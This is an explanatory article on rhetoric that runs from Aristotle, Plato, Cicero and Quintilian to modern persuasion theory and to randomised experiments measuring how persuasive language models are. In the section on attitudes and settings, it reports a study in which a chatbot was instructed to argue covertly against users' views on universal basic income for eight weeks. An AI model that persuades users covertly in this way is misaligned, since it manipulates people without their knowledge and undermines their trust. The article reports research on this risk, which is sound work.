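# Rhetoric and persuasive text written by language models

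## What is rhetoric, and how is persuasion measured?

Rhetoric is the art of finding and using what persuades an audience, and also the study of that art. Greek and Roman teachers developed it for citizens who had to speak in law courts and political assemblies, and their handbooks shaped teaching through the Middle Ages and the Renaissance. Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and generate written replies to written input, now produce persuasive prose too. Their output includes arguments for policies, appeals for donations and text that changes people's minds about conspiracy theories. Researchers use randomised experiments to measure how persuasive this writing is, mostly by studying political attitudes.

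### Rhetoric and its neighbours

In *Rhetoric* (fourth century BC), the philosopher Aristotle defined rhetoric as the ability to see, whatever the situation, "the available means of persuasion". This definition does not require the speaker to succeed. A speaker can find everything worth saying to a jury and still lose, just as a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never be well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) explains that a speaker may fail because the audience is biased, partisan, stubborn or corrupt, which no skill in speaking can change. The Roman orator Cicero used the same medical comparison in *On Invention* to distinguish the speaker's duty, speaking in a way suited to persuading, from the speaker's goal, persuading the audience. Experiments measure only whether the audience is persuaded, so a text can be good rhetoric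 and still fail to persuade anyone in a particular sample.

Persuasion is a wider term than rhetoric. It means changing what someone believes, feels or does by communicating with them, without force, and it doesn't require words. The Roman teacher Quintilian noted in *Institutio Oratoria* (English translation 1920) that money, rank and beauty also persuade. When Antonius defended Manius Aquilius in court, he tore open his client's robe to show the scars of old battles, and people believed that the sight won the acquittal. People also believed that Phryne escaped condemnation because of her body rather than the speech of her advocate, Hyperides. Quintilian concluded that "persuasion" was too broad a definition of the orator's aim, and instead defined rhetoric as "the science of speaking well".

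A speaker starts from what the audience already accepts, whereas a proof in geometry starts from established principles and holds whoever is listening. This is why Aristotle says a statement is "persuasive because there is somebody whom it persuades". People deliberate only about things that could be otherwise, such as whether to invade a neighbour or build a border wall, and no one can settle these questions the way one settles a theorem. Aristotle still gave argument an important role in rhetoric, because he thought people are most easily persuaded when they believe they have seen something proved.

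Persuasion requires a listener who could refuse. Coercion changes what people do by force or threat, and can leave their opinions as they were. A legend told by Cicero illustrates the difference, though it is weak as history. People lived like beasts and settled everything by strength until a wise and eloquent man talked them into living together. Cicero said only eloquence could have brought the strongest to submit to law of their own free will. Quintilian objected that nomads without cities or laws also send ambassadors, accuse and defend one another, and judge some people better speakers than others.

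Many people now use "rhetoric" to mean decoration, or fine words in place of substance. *Style*, a page in Brigham Young University's online guide to rhetoric, connects this usage with the great attention rhetoricians gave to linguistic form, and notes that the Latin *ornare* meant to equip or fit out. Ornament in that sense equips a thought for its purpose. Quintilian devoted more work to style than to any other part of rhetoric, but he called subject matter the backbone of a speech and insisted that speakers should do nothing for the sake of words alone.

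Manipulation is influence that works by getting round or impairing a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

### Three occasions and five tasks

Aristotle classified speeches by their listeners. Members of an assembly decide about the future, so a deliberative, or political, speaker argues for or against a course of action by its advantage or harm. Jurors decide about the past, so a speaker in court accuses or defends on grounds of justice. Listeners at a ceremony such as a funeral are spectators, and the speaker praises or blames by the standard of honour, mainly with an eye to the present. Speakers show which standard applies by what they refuse to concede. A litigant may admit the act and even the damage, but never the injustice. Aristotle observed that political speakers are often untroubled by the injustice of enslaving innocent neighbours, but will not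 admit that their proposal is against the city's interest. Those who praise Achilles praise him for choosing to avenge his friend though he knew he would die for it. Most experiments on language models deal with deliberative speech in this scheme, since they ask people to support a policy or give to a cause.

Within any of these speeches a persuader relies on character, emotion and argument. The work of preparing the speech is a separate matter, and Roman teachers divided it into five tasks. BYU's *Rhetorica ad Herennium (1st Cent. B.C.)*, an outline of the earliest systematic Roman handbook, has the same five as Cicero:

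- **Invention** is finding things to say, true or probable, that make the case plausible. It does not mean making things up.
- **Arrangement** puts that material in order.
- **Style** fits words and sentences to it.
- **Memory** keeps matter and words in the speaker's mind.
- **Delivery** governs voice and body.

Some teachers wanted to drop memory and delivery from the parts of rhetoric because they considered them natural gifts rather than learned skills. Quintilian kept both, arguing that a speaker without memory cannot put everything in its proper place and that a bad voice or an awkward gesture can ruin the rest. A typed conversation has no voice or gesture, so a human or machine persuader has to rely mostly on invention, arrangement and style.

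### What a language model is

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage, and it writes by repeating that step. Its developer then applies post-training, which shapes how the model answers, for instance by having it imitate good conversations or by rewarding answers that score well. Whoever deploys the model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see, so the same model can be a neutral assistant on one website and an advocate on another. For the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave models one of eight sets of instructions. One told the model simply to be as persuasive as it could, while another told it to concentrate on facts and evidence.

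A model can persuade through a one-off message, such as a leaflet or an email, or through a conversation. The message is complete before anyone reads it, whereas in a conversation the model can answer objections as the reader raises them. This makes conversation closer to what Aristotle called dialectic, the question-and-answer debate of philosophers, than to the continuous speech he had in mind for rhetoric. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two formats using GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, both since replaced by newer models. Conversation moved opinion further than a 200-word message did, by 2.94 points on a 0–100 scale with GPT-4o and by 3.60 with GPT-4.5. The GPT-4o gap can also be described as "41% more persuasive", which makes it sound much larger. The comparison does not isolate the effect of interaction, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and so also gave people more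 to read.

### How a persuasion experiment works

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders using a design that is now common. Each participant first rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy by answering three questions on a 0–100 scale, and the researchers averaged the answers. Software then randomly assigned the participant to a typed conversation with an AI arguing for the position, a human arguing for it, or, in the control group, an AI chatting about a neutral, non-political subject. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. After their conversation, every participant answered the three questions again.

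The basic calculation is a subtraction:

*effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group*

The researchers refine the estimate with a statistical model that accounts for each person's starting rating, the issue and the number of conversations the person had already had. Starting ratings explain much of the variation in final ratings, so accounting for them makes the estimate more precise.

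Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is evidence that the conversation had an effect. If people chose their own conversations, those who picked a political argument might already be more curious or more open to change. Even with random assignment, the groups can become less alike when people drop out. In two of their studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that slightly fewer participants dropped out of the AI and control groups than out of the groups with human persuaders. They recalculated the results under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people, and the AI was still more persuasive than the humans.

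The control conversation helps account for changes that the arguments didn't cause. People often answer a question somewhat differently the second time, and a pleasant 15 minutes with a chatbot might make anyone more agreeable. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute both changes to the persuader. Some studies use a control group that has no conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the control group watched an unrelated video or, on one of the two issues, browsed a blank page. A difference from that group combines the effect of the arguments with any effect of chatting itself.

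Researchers preregister a study by publishing their questions and planned analysis before they collect data. This stops them from trying twenty analyses and reporting the most flattering one. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments but not a follow-up survey some months later, and they disclose this.

Each estimate comes with a margin of error. Untrained human persuaders in the same research moved attitudes by 4.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 6.1. The interval is a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If an interval includes zero, the experiment has not ruled out that the persuasion had no effect.

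### Reading the result

In an invented example, a treated group reads a persuasive text and then averages 58 on a 0–100 scale of support for some policy, while the control group averages 50. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average, is 25. The effect is 58 − 50 = 8 points, or 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 standard deviations.

Researchers can use the second figure to compare studies that use different scales. If answers follow a bell curve, 0.32 means that a randomly chosen treated reader would score higher than a randomly chosen control reader about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The figure depends on how much people's answers varied to begin with. The same 8 points would be half a standard deviation on a topic where the standard deviation was 16.

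The 8 is a change in readers' average position on the scale, so the experiment does not show that "8% of people were converted", as a newspaper might report. Suppose that without the text, 50 of every 100 readers would be at 25, against the policy, and the other 50 at 75, in favour. The average is then 50 and the standard deviation 25, as in the example. If the text moves every reader up by 8 points, they finish at 33 and 83, and the average rises to 58 without anyone changing sides. If the text instead moves 16 opponents from 25 to 75 and leaves the other 84 readers where they were, nearly a third of the opponents become supporters, but the average is again 58, so we cannot distinguish the two cases from the averages alone.

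Conversions therefore need to be counted separately. In the first two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's average effect was 13.9 points. Across their research, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders. The AI did not cause all of the conversions in the 48%, since some people near the middle of the scale would have crossed it after any conversation.

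### Attitudes, actions and settings

Attitudes, recorded by ratings on a scale, need not change together with behaviour, such as signing a petition or giving money. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. The meaning of a percentage point also depends on the behaviour measured. For petitions, it is one more person in every hundred who signs, while in an experiment where participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, it is one more penny per participant on average.

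The setting of a study matters as much as the outcome it measures. Most of this evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to read or discuss persuasive material and often ask for their opinion immediately afterwards. In a field experiment, people may encounter the material during their ordinary activities, but they may also ignore it or never see it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) used both designs. The researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before any persuasion began. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group had a chatbot instructed to argue covertly against their view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. At the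 end, some of those who had used the ordinary chatbot held a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, as in a survey experiment, and their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations. On a scale with the spread of the invented example, these shifts would be less than one point and nine points. The smaller figure reflects how rarely ordinary use gave the covert chatbot a chance to make its case, whereas the survey design guarantees that the conversation happens.

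## Is rhetoric an art or a form of flattery?

An experiment can show that a speaker changed people's minds without showing that the speaker understood the subject or left the audience better off. Greek philosophers were arguing about both points soon after teachers began selling lessons in public speaking in the fifth century BC. Plato argued against those teachers in two dialogues, *Gorgias* and *Phaedrus*, and most later defences of rhetoric reply to him in some way.

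### The teachers and the comparison with drugs

Little of what the early teachers wrote survives, and much of what we know about them comes from Plato, who was hostile to them. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (English translation 1914), Socrates describes their specialities. Thrasymachus could rouse a crowd to anger and then soothe it. Tisias taught people to argue from what is probable, and to lie when the truth is less plausible. Suppose a weak but brave man beats up a strong coward and steals his cloak. According to Tisias, the weak man should ask the court how someone his size could have attacked someone so big, and the coward, who won't admit to cowardice, should say that the man had help.

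The most famous of these teachers was Gorgias, from Leontini in Sicily. In his *Encomium of Helen* (English translation 1972), he defends Helen, whom the poets blamed for causing the Trojan War by leaving her husband. He argues that she went to Troy because of the gods, force, speech or love, and that she is innocent in every case. To explain why she would be innocent if speech persuaded her, he compares its effect on the soul (which for Greek writers includes the mind and the feelings) to that of drugs on the body. Just as some drugs end a disease and others end a life, some speeches make their hearers bold, while others "drug and bewitch the soul with a kind of evil persuasion".

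Gorgias also argues that speech has this power because people rely on opinion, which is easy to change. They have to do so on most subjects because nobody remembers the whole past, sees everything in the present or knows the future. Astronomers, for example, replace one opinion with another about things that nobody can check by looking. In debates, a single speech "written with art but not spoken with truth" can sway a large crowd.

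Gorgias's acquittal of Helen works only if persuasion is close to compulsion. If she could have thought over what she heard and refused, she shares the blame. The Greek text is damaged at this point, and translators disagree about whether Gorgias gave persuasion the same power as necessity or only the appearance of it. He ends by calling the speech a diversion for himself, so he may not have meant all of it seriously.

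### Plato's argument in the *Gorgias*

Plato's *Gorgias*, from the early fourth century BC, is an imagined conversation in which Socrates questions Gorgias, then his pupil Polus, then Callicles, an Athenian with political ambitions. Gorgias says he has often visited the sick with his brother, a physician, and persuaded patients to take medicine or undergo surgery when the physician could not. He adds that a speaker would beat a physician if the two competed before an assembly for the post of state physician. Socrates gets him to admit that the speaker would win only if the audience knew no medicine. The speaker knows none either, so "the ignorant is more persuasive with the ignorant than he who has knowledge".

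Gorgias's two stories support different conclusions. His brother's patients got the treatment a physician had chosen, so his skill put medical knowledge to use. In the election, the same skill keeps the person with medical knowledge out of the job.

Gorgias argues that a teacher of rhetoric is no more to blame for a pupil's misuse of it than a boxing trainer is when a pupil hits his own father. He then agrees that he would teach justice to any pupil who lacked it, and that a person who knows what justice is will act justly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* points out that these claims contradict the first, because such a pupil could never misuse rhetoric. But the contradiction depends on Socrates' assumption that knowing what is just makes people just, which a defender of Gorgias could reject.

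Polus takes over and asks what Socrates himself thinks rhetoric is. The answer that Plato gives Socrates, which he develops later with Callicles, runs as follows:

1. An art seeks the good of whatever it looks after.
2. A person who has an art can explain the nature of what it works on and why its methods succeed.
3. Rhetoric seeks to please its audience, whether or not the pleasure does them any good.
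4. Speakers work by a knack. They remember what has usually pleased people and do it again, without being able to say why it pleases.
5. Rhetoric is therefore a branch of flattery and not an art.

Socrates fits this into a scheme of four arts, each with an imitation that passes itself off as the real thing.

| What is looked after | Art | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Gymnastics | Self-adornment |
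| Body | Medicine | Cookery |
| Soul | Legislation | Sophistry |
| Soul | Justice | Rhetoric |

Socrates says that cooks pretend to know which foods are best for the body, and that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before boys over who understood food, "the doctor would starve to death". Rhetoric is to justice as cookery is to medicine, because the speaker tells a court what it will enjoy hearing, and the court mistakes this for knowledge of what is just.

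Plato's two complaints about rhetoric, that it aims at pleasure and that it is only a knack, are independent of each other. Someone who had studied why flattery works could explain his methods and would still be a flatterer. An honest politician might speak well by instinct and do the city good. Plato needs both complaints to be true of the same people. He supports the claim about pleasure mostly with examples, such as flute-playing, tragedy and politicians' speeches.

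Callicles objects that some politicians care about the public. Socrates grants that there could be a noble kind of rhetoric, which tries to say what is best "whether welcome or unwelcome", and asks who has ever practised it. Callicles can't think of anyone living, but suggests Pericles and three other statesmen of the past. Socrates replies that they satisfied the city's desires whether or not doing so made it better. His charge of flattery therefore applies only to rhetoric as Athenians practised it.

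### What a true art would need

In the *Phaedrus*, Plato describes a better kind of rhetoric. Socrates imagines a man who calls himself a physician because he can make patients warm or cold, or make them vomit, but who doesn't know which patients need these treatments, or when, or how much. Phaedrus says that real physicians would think him crazy. Socrates believes the writers of rhetorical handbooks are in much the same position. They teach brevity, repetition and tearful appeals, which are only the preliminaries of the art, and leave their pupils to work out how to use them. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates used medicine to show what rhetoric lacked, but here he says the two arts have much the same method, because a physician has to analyse the nature of the body and a speaker has to analyse the nature of the soul.

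A speaker with the true art knows the truth about the subject, and can define it and divide it into its kinds. He also knows the kinds of soul and the kinds of speech, and why a certain speech persuades one sort of person but not another. He then has to recognise which sort of person he is addressing, and judge when to speak and when to keep quiet. Written speeches can do neither. Socrates compares them to paintings, because their words stay the same whatever anyone asks and reach suitable and unsuitable readers alike.

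Socrates raises an objection on behalf of Tisias, that courts care about what is convincing, not what is true. He replies that people accept the probable because it resembles the truth, and that whoever knows the truth is best at finding resemblances to it. This reply is one of the weaker arguments in the dialogue. An advocate defending a small man accused of beating a big man and taking his cloak could ask how someone so small could have done it. He wouldn't need to know who took the cloak, only what jurors find likely.

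Requiring speakers to understand souls is a better answer to the complaint that rhetoric is only a knack, because a speaker with this knowledge could explain why a speech works. But the speaker could also use it to exploit any kind of soul. Plato's true speaker would therefore have to know what is good as well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that only a philosopher could meet all these conditions.

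### Four replies

Isocrates ran a school in Athens that competed with Plato's. At the end of the *Phaedrus*, Socrates predicts great things for the young Isocrates because "something of philosophy is inborn in his mind". Isocrates wrote the *Antidosis* (English translation 1929) in old age, as a defence speech for an imaginary trial. In it he repeats the argument about the boxing trainer. He also says that people have cities and laws because they can persuade one another, a claim Cicero later made in his legend of the eloquent founder. Isocrates adds that we use the same arguments when we think a problem through alone as when we speak in public, so if he is right, giving up rhetoric would also mean giving up much of our thinking.

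Isocrates disagrees with Plato mainly about knowledge. He argues that human beings cannot have a science that tells them for certain what to do or say, so the wise person is the one whose conjectures generally arrive at the best course. If he is right, political speech doesn't have to meet the standard of medicine, and it's unfair to condemn speakers for lacking exact knowledge of justice, since nobody has it. Isocrates also denies that rhetoric aims only at pleasure. He says that no art can make a depraved person honest, but that people who want to speak well will choose great causes and try to earn a good name, because audiences trust those they respect. This second argument is weaker, because a good name helps a speaker whether or not he deserves it, and Plato's complaint was about people who only seem to have what they claim.

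Aristotle, who studied under Plato, opened his *Rhetoric* by calling rhetoric "the counterpart of Dialectic". In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates had called it the counterpart of cookery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Plato's students may have taken Aristotle's line as a provocation or a joke. The comparison also implies that rhetoric can be a method without having its own subject matter, since dialectic is one. Aristotle then denies that speakers have only a knack. He argues that some succeed through practice and others spontaneously, but we can ask why they succeed in either case, and answering that question is the work of an art.

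Aristotle also denies that an art must seek the good of those it affects. Strength, health, wealth and generalship can all do great harm when misused, and a sophist differs from an honest reasoner in purpose, not in ability. Aristotle plays down the danger partly because he thinks true and just positions are naturally easier to argue for. He agrees with Plato about the existing handbooks, which taught speakers to appeal to a juror's anger or pity instead of the facts of the case. He compares this to bending a carpenter's rule before using it. But his own theory includes emotion as one of its three means of persuasion.

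Cicero answered Plato by describing an orator who has the knowledge Plato found missing. *On the Ideal Orator* (55 BC) argues that words have no basis without content, and that content is unclear without words. Quintilian reports Cicero's view that eloquence comes from wisdom, and that for a long time the same people taught both morals and speaking. On this view, a speaker need not be ignorant of his subject. But Cicero also concedes a good deal to Plato. Crassus, a character in the dialogue, claims justice and truth as part of an orator's studies but then, as Quintilian notes, admits that orators must learn about them from the philosophers.

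Quintilian built goodness into the definition of the orator. He borrowed the elder Cato's phrase "a good man, skilled in speaking", and said that nobody could be an orator without being good. Some of his reasons were practical. Greed and envy disturb even people's sleep and leave no room for study, and a court may disbelieve a known scoundrel even when he is telling the truth. Quintilian answered the objection that Demosthenes and Cicero had faults by first defending their characters, then saying that, strictly speaking, neither was a perfect orator. This preserves his definition, but a bad man who speaks well can still win his case, even if he doesn't qualify as an orator.

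Quintilian thought Plato was really on his side, and complained that most critics of rhetoric knew the *Gorgias* only from badly chosen extracts. *What Quintilian Wants Plato to Want* makes the same complaint about Quintilian. He quotes the statement that a rhetorician must be just and treats it as the conclusion of Socrates's argument with Gorgias, but in the dialogue Socrates uses it to catch Gorgias in a contradiction.

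None of the four replies solves the problem raised by the election of the state physician. Aristotle blames the speakers when a just case loses, so he would tell the doctor to learn to speak, and Cicero would tell the speaker to learn some medicine. But the voters still know no medicine, so they cannot reliably tell if one of the candidates has ignored this advice.

### Locke and a democratic defence

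The English philosopher John Locke revived the attack in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He accepted figures of speech in writing meant to please. In writing meant to inform, he accepted order and clearness but thought the rest of rhetoric served only to "insinuate wrong ideas, move the passions, and thereby mislead the judgment". Plato had asked whether speakers knew what was good for their audience, whereas Locke worried about the words themselves and assumed that a writer could remove the ornament without changing the ideas. Cicero's view that words and content depend on each other counts against this assumption. Locke's own prose also counts against it, since he illustrates the appeal of eloquence by comparing it to the beauty of women.

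In *Saving Persuasion* (2006), the political theorist Bryan Garsten defends rhetoric against Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant, who all distrusted orators. He argues that each of them wanted citizens to give up some of their own judgement in favour of a common authority, such as a sovereign or a shared public reason. A persuader instead has to start from what listeners already think and feel, and then leave the decision to them. Garsten accepts that persuasion can turn into manipulation, or into pandering, which is close to what Plato meant by flattery. He thinks democracies should try to contain these risks without giving up on persuasion.

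The answer depends largely on how well listeners judge. Garsten draws on Aristotle, who thought people judge better when their own interests are at stake. Jurors decide other people's affairs, so they tend to listen for enjoyment and give in to whichever side pleases them. Members of an assembly are deciding about their own vital interests, and are better at noticing when a speaker wanders off the point. Gorgias's example of an election for a doctor is hard to reconcile with this view, because the voters have every reason to want a good doctor, yet he expects them to choose the speaker.

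## By what means does a speech or text persuade?

The voters in Gorgias's election can't judge the two candidates' medical skill, so they will probably judge their character. Aristotle says we believe good people more readily than others on any subject, and most of all when nobody can be certain and opinions differ.

Aristotle thinks character, emotion and argument are the three means of persuasion that a speaker can create by art. He says little about why there are exactly three, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they match the speaker, listener and subject that every speech has. Speakers also use witnesses and contracts, but these exist before the speech begins.

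### Character

Aristotle thought a speaker's character might be the most effective means of persuasion, yet he spends only about fifteen lines on how to use it. Listeners have to see practical wisdom, virtue and goodwill in the speaker. An adviser without practical wisdom may be wrong. A clever adviser without virtue may know the best course and recommend another. Even a wise and honest adviser may keep the best advice to himself if he doesn't care what happens to his listeners. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of the passage, listeners who see all three qualities have no rational ground for doubting the advice.

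The speaker has to create this impression in the speech itself. A good reputation isn't part of the art of rhetoric, and even an outstandingly virtuous person has to show virtue through words, though a fraud can choose the same words. The experiments on UK policy by Hackenburg and colleagues come close to a pure case, since any character participants saw in their unidentified partner came from the text.

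### Emotion

Aristotle cares about emotions because they change judgements. Jurors who feel friendly towards the accused think he did little or no wrong, and angry jurors think the opposite. A speaker who wants to produce an emotion has to know what it consists of, so Aristotle defines the emotions one by one. He defines anger, for example, as a painful desire for conspicuous revenge for a conspicuous and undeserved slight to oneself or one's friends.

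From this definition a speaker can work out what an angry audience has to believe and feel:

- **There was a slight.** Aristotle recognises three kinds: contempt, spite and insolence, which means shaming someone for the pleasure of it.
- **Somebody in particular is to blame.** People get angry with Cleon, he says, and not with mankind.
- **They are in a state that makes anger easy.** Someone already in pain or want is quick to anger, especially at those who make light of it, as a sick man is with people who disregard his illness.

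Aristotle adds that anger is partly pleasant, because angry people look forward to revenge and imagine it. Nobody aims at what they think they can't get, so if a speaker makes revenge look hopeless, the audience will probably stop being angry.

On this account, people's emotions depend largely on what they believe about the case. A speaker can therefore arouse anger by making claims, and a listener can ask whether those claims are true. A listener who learns that the alleged insult never happened has no reason to stay angry. This may also explain why Aristotle could attack the handbooks for their emotional appeals and still include emotion among his own means of persuasion. Scholars once blamed the conflict on a second author or a clumsy editor. A more recent explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that Aristotle objected to ready-made outbursts that could go into any speech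 but accepted emotion that arises from the facts at issue.

### Argument

Aristotle's name for a deductive argument in a speech is the enthymeme. To make an audience believe something new, the speaker finds something they already accept and shows that the new claim follows from it. Aristotle illustrates this with the athlete Dorieus. Fully written out, the argument has three lines:

1. Dorieus has won at the Olympic games.
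2. The prize at the Olympic games is a crown.
3. Therefore Dorieus has won a contest with a crown as its prize.

The speaker only needs to say that he won at Olympia, because everybody in Greece knows what the prize is and the listeners add that premise for themselves.

Many later writers defined the enthymeme as an argument with a missing premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this definition, since an enthymeme with every premise stated is still an enthymeme. Aristotle's advice to be brief is about choosing premises well. An audience won't be persuaded by an argument that starts from something they doubt, and untrained listeners won't be able to follow one that starts too far from its conclusion and proves every step.

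Leaving out a premise can also hide that it is false. Aristotle discusses the argument that a man has a fever because he is breathing fast. The unstated premise is that everyone who breathes fast has a fever. People can breathe hard without having a fever, so the argument is refutable even if the man is breathing fast. A listener who supplies the premise without thinking may miss the error, which is obvious when the premise is stated.

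The alternative to an enthymeme is an example, which argues from known cases to a similar one. Peisistratus and Theagenes of Megara each asked for a bodyguard and used it to become a despot. A speaker might therefore argue that Dionysius, who is asking for a bodyguard, must be planning the same. The argument depends on choosing the right resemblance, since a man might also want a bodyguard because his life is in danger. Aristotle thought speeches full of examples were just as persuasive as those full of enthymemes, but that enthymemes got louder applause.

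Speakers find arguments with the help of topics (in Greek *topoi*, "places"), which are patterns of argument that fit many subjects. One pattern is that if something fails where it is most likely, it will fail where it is less likely, as in "If not even the gods know everything, human beings can hardly do so." Another is that whatever is true of a whole class is true of each kind within it. A speaker can work backwards from the conclusion with this second pattern. To prove that plants take in food, he needs the premise that all living things do, since plants are living things, and he has to check that his audience accepts it. Aristotle compared a teacher who made pupils memorise finished arguments to someone who claimed to teach shoemaking and handed out shoes.

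### One appeal in three versions

Suppose a resident wants the council to build a pedestrian crossing on Hill Street, outside a primary school. (The street and its accidents are invented.) An appeal that relies on character might go like this:

> I drove a bus along Hill Street for twenty-two years. When parents first asked for a crossing, I spoke against it because it would hold up the buses. It will, but I have watched children run across that road every afternoon since, and I was wrong. My own children left the school long ago.

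The driver's years of driving suggest practical wisdom, and he seems honest because he admits a mistake and a cost. Since he has no children at the school, his concern appears to be for other people's. Almost nothing in the appeal is evidence about the road.

An appeal to emotion could describe one afternoon:

> On Tuesday a six-year-old stood at the kerb on Hill Street, holding her little brother's hand. She looked both ways, as we all taught her to. The van came round the bend too fast to stop, and she dragged him back by his hood. Parents had written to the council about that bend three times, and nobody had written back.

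Aristotle defined pity as pain at an undeserved harm that we can imagine happening soon to ourselves or someone close to us. The girl did everything right, and any parent can picture the scene. The unanswered letters then add a slight and someone to blame for it, which anger requires. But the council can't tell from the story whether this happens every week or happened once.

The last version uses an argument:

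> The council built a crossing on Mill Road after two accidents in five years. Hill Street has had four.

The resident leaves the reader to supply both the conclusion and the premise that a more dangerous road deserves at least as much protection. A councillor could reply that none of the Hill Street accidents involved a pedestrian. In practice, a good letter would combine all three, and the bus driver would be a good person to cite the figures.

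### Teaching, delighting and moving

In *Orator* (46 BC), Cicero described persuasion as three duties: to teach the audience or prove the case to them, to delight them, and to move them. He gave each duty its own style. A speaker proves in plain language, delights in a more polished middle style, and saves the grand style for moving people. Cicero thought that moving the audience was what won cases, but that a speaker who used the grand style for everything would seem mad.

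Aristotle does not list delight as a separate means of persuasion among his three, and Plato had treated the wish to please as the mark of flattery. Cicero includes it because a bored jury stops listening, and then the proof is wasted. Much of the delight comes from figures of speech, which are deliberate departures from the plainest way of saying something. These figures can also affect how convincing a sentence seems.

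Antithesis sets contrasting ideas in matching grammar. In *Rasselas* (1759), Samuel Johnson has a princess say that "marriage has many pains, but celibacy has no pleasures". She compares the pains of marriage with the pleasures of celibacy and leaves out the pleasures of marriage, but the balanced halves make it sound as if she has weighed both lives.

Repetition can hold a passage together while its content changes. In his speech of June 1940, Winston Churchill began clause after clause with "we shall fight" as he moved from the beaches to the landing grounds, the fields, the streets and the hills. The sequence of places describes an army retreating inland, but the repeated opening makes it a promise to keep fighting.

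Groups of three work because two items are enough to set up a pattern and the third completes it. In Julius Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered", the first two verbs describe things anyone could do, and the third has the same form, so conquering sounds just as easy.

In *A Rhetoric of Motives* (1950), the American critic Kenneth Burke thought that people who join in with the form of a statement are readier to agree with its content, even if they doubted it at first. He quoted a slogan of the time that whoever controls Berlin controls Germany, whoever controls Germany controls Europe, and whoever controls Europe controls the world. By the second step, listeners can tell how the sentence will end, and they want it to end that way.

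### Three modern theories

Burke's main idea was identification. A speaker persuades an audience by showing that he shares its way of talking, its interests or its background, as when a politician tells farmers that he was once a farm boy. Aristotle thought speakers win trust by seeming wise and good. Identification explains how an audience can trust someone who shows no particular wisdom. Burke also thought that identification owes more to dull daily repetition than to any single brilliant speech, which makes it hard to study by giving people one message and measuring what happens.

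Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca wanted to explain how people reason about values, a question on which formal logic offered little help. In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), they defined the aim of argument as gaining or strengthening an audience's adherence to a claim. Adherence comes in degrees, so it can be worth arguing for what people already believe. A speech at a war memorial may change nobody's opinion but still make the audience more willing to act on their beliefs.

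Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca proposed a standard for good argument that depends on an audience, but not just on the people in the room. They called it the universal audience, which consists of all reasonable people as the speaker imagines them. Someone who tells residents that a crossing will raise the value of their houses is addressing a particular audience, while someone who cites the danger to children is trying to give reasons that anybody should accept. However, each speaker imagines reasonable people who resemble himself, and Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca accepted that every culture has its own idea of the universal audience. The idea can't guarantee that an argument is sound, but it gives a writer a reason to ask whether an outsider would grant the premises.

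In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into parts. The claim is the conclusion, the data are the facts offered for it, and the warrant is the rule that connects the two. In his example, the claim is that a man called Harry is a British subject, the data are that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If someone questions the warrant, the arguer gives backing for it, here the nationality laws. The arguer can also qualify the claim with the word "presumably" and state exceptions in a rebuttal, such as a child with two foreign parents.

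Toulmin's terms fit Aristotle's example too. The victory at Olympia is the data, and the familiar fact about the prize is the unstated warrant. Toulmin's scheme helps locate a disagreement. On Hill Street, a councillor who says there were only two accidents disputes the data, while one who thinks accident counts are a poor guide to where crossings should go disputes the warrant. More accident reports would answer only the first councillor.

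### Careful and cue-driven readers

None of these theories predicts when a reader will follow the argument and when the bus driver's honest manner will be enough to persuade them. Psychologists had the same problem when attributing a message to an expert made it more persuasive in some experiments, made no difference in others, and made it less persuasive in a few. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) explains these differences by how much the audience thinks about the message.

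In the elaboration likelihood model, "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments and relating them to what one already knows. People who do a lot of it take the "central route" and are persuaded if their resulting thoughts are mostly favourable. People who do little take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues, such as an expert source, an attractive speaker or the number of reasons given. Which route they take depends on motivation and ability. For example, a parent at a nearby school has a motive to study a street's accident figures that a driver passing through lacks. O'Keefe's *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* reports that researchers have reduced people's ability to think by adding beeps to a recorded message or making listeners watch a bank of flashing lights.

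Petty and Cacioppo compare the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and works out each answer. The other picks "b" because the last two answers were "c". The second student may be thinking quite hard, but about exams in general rather than the subject.

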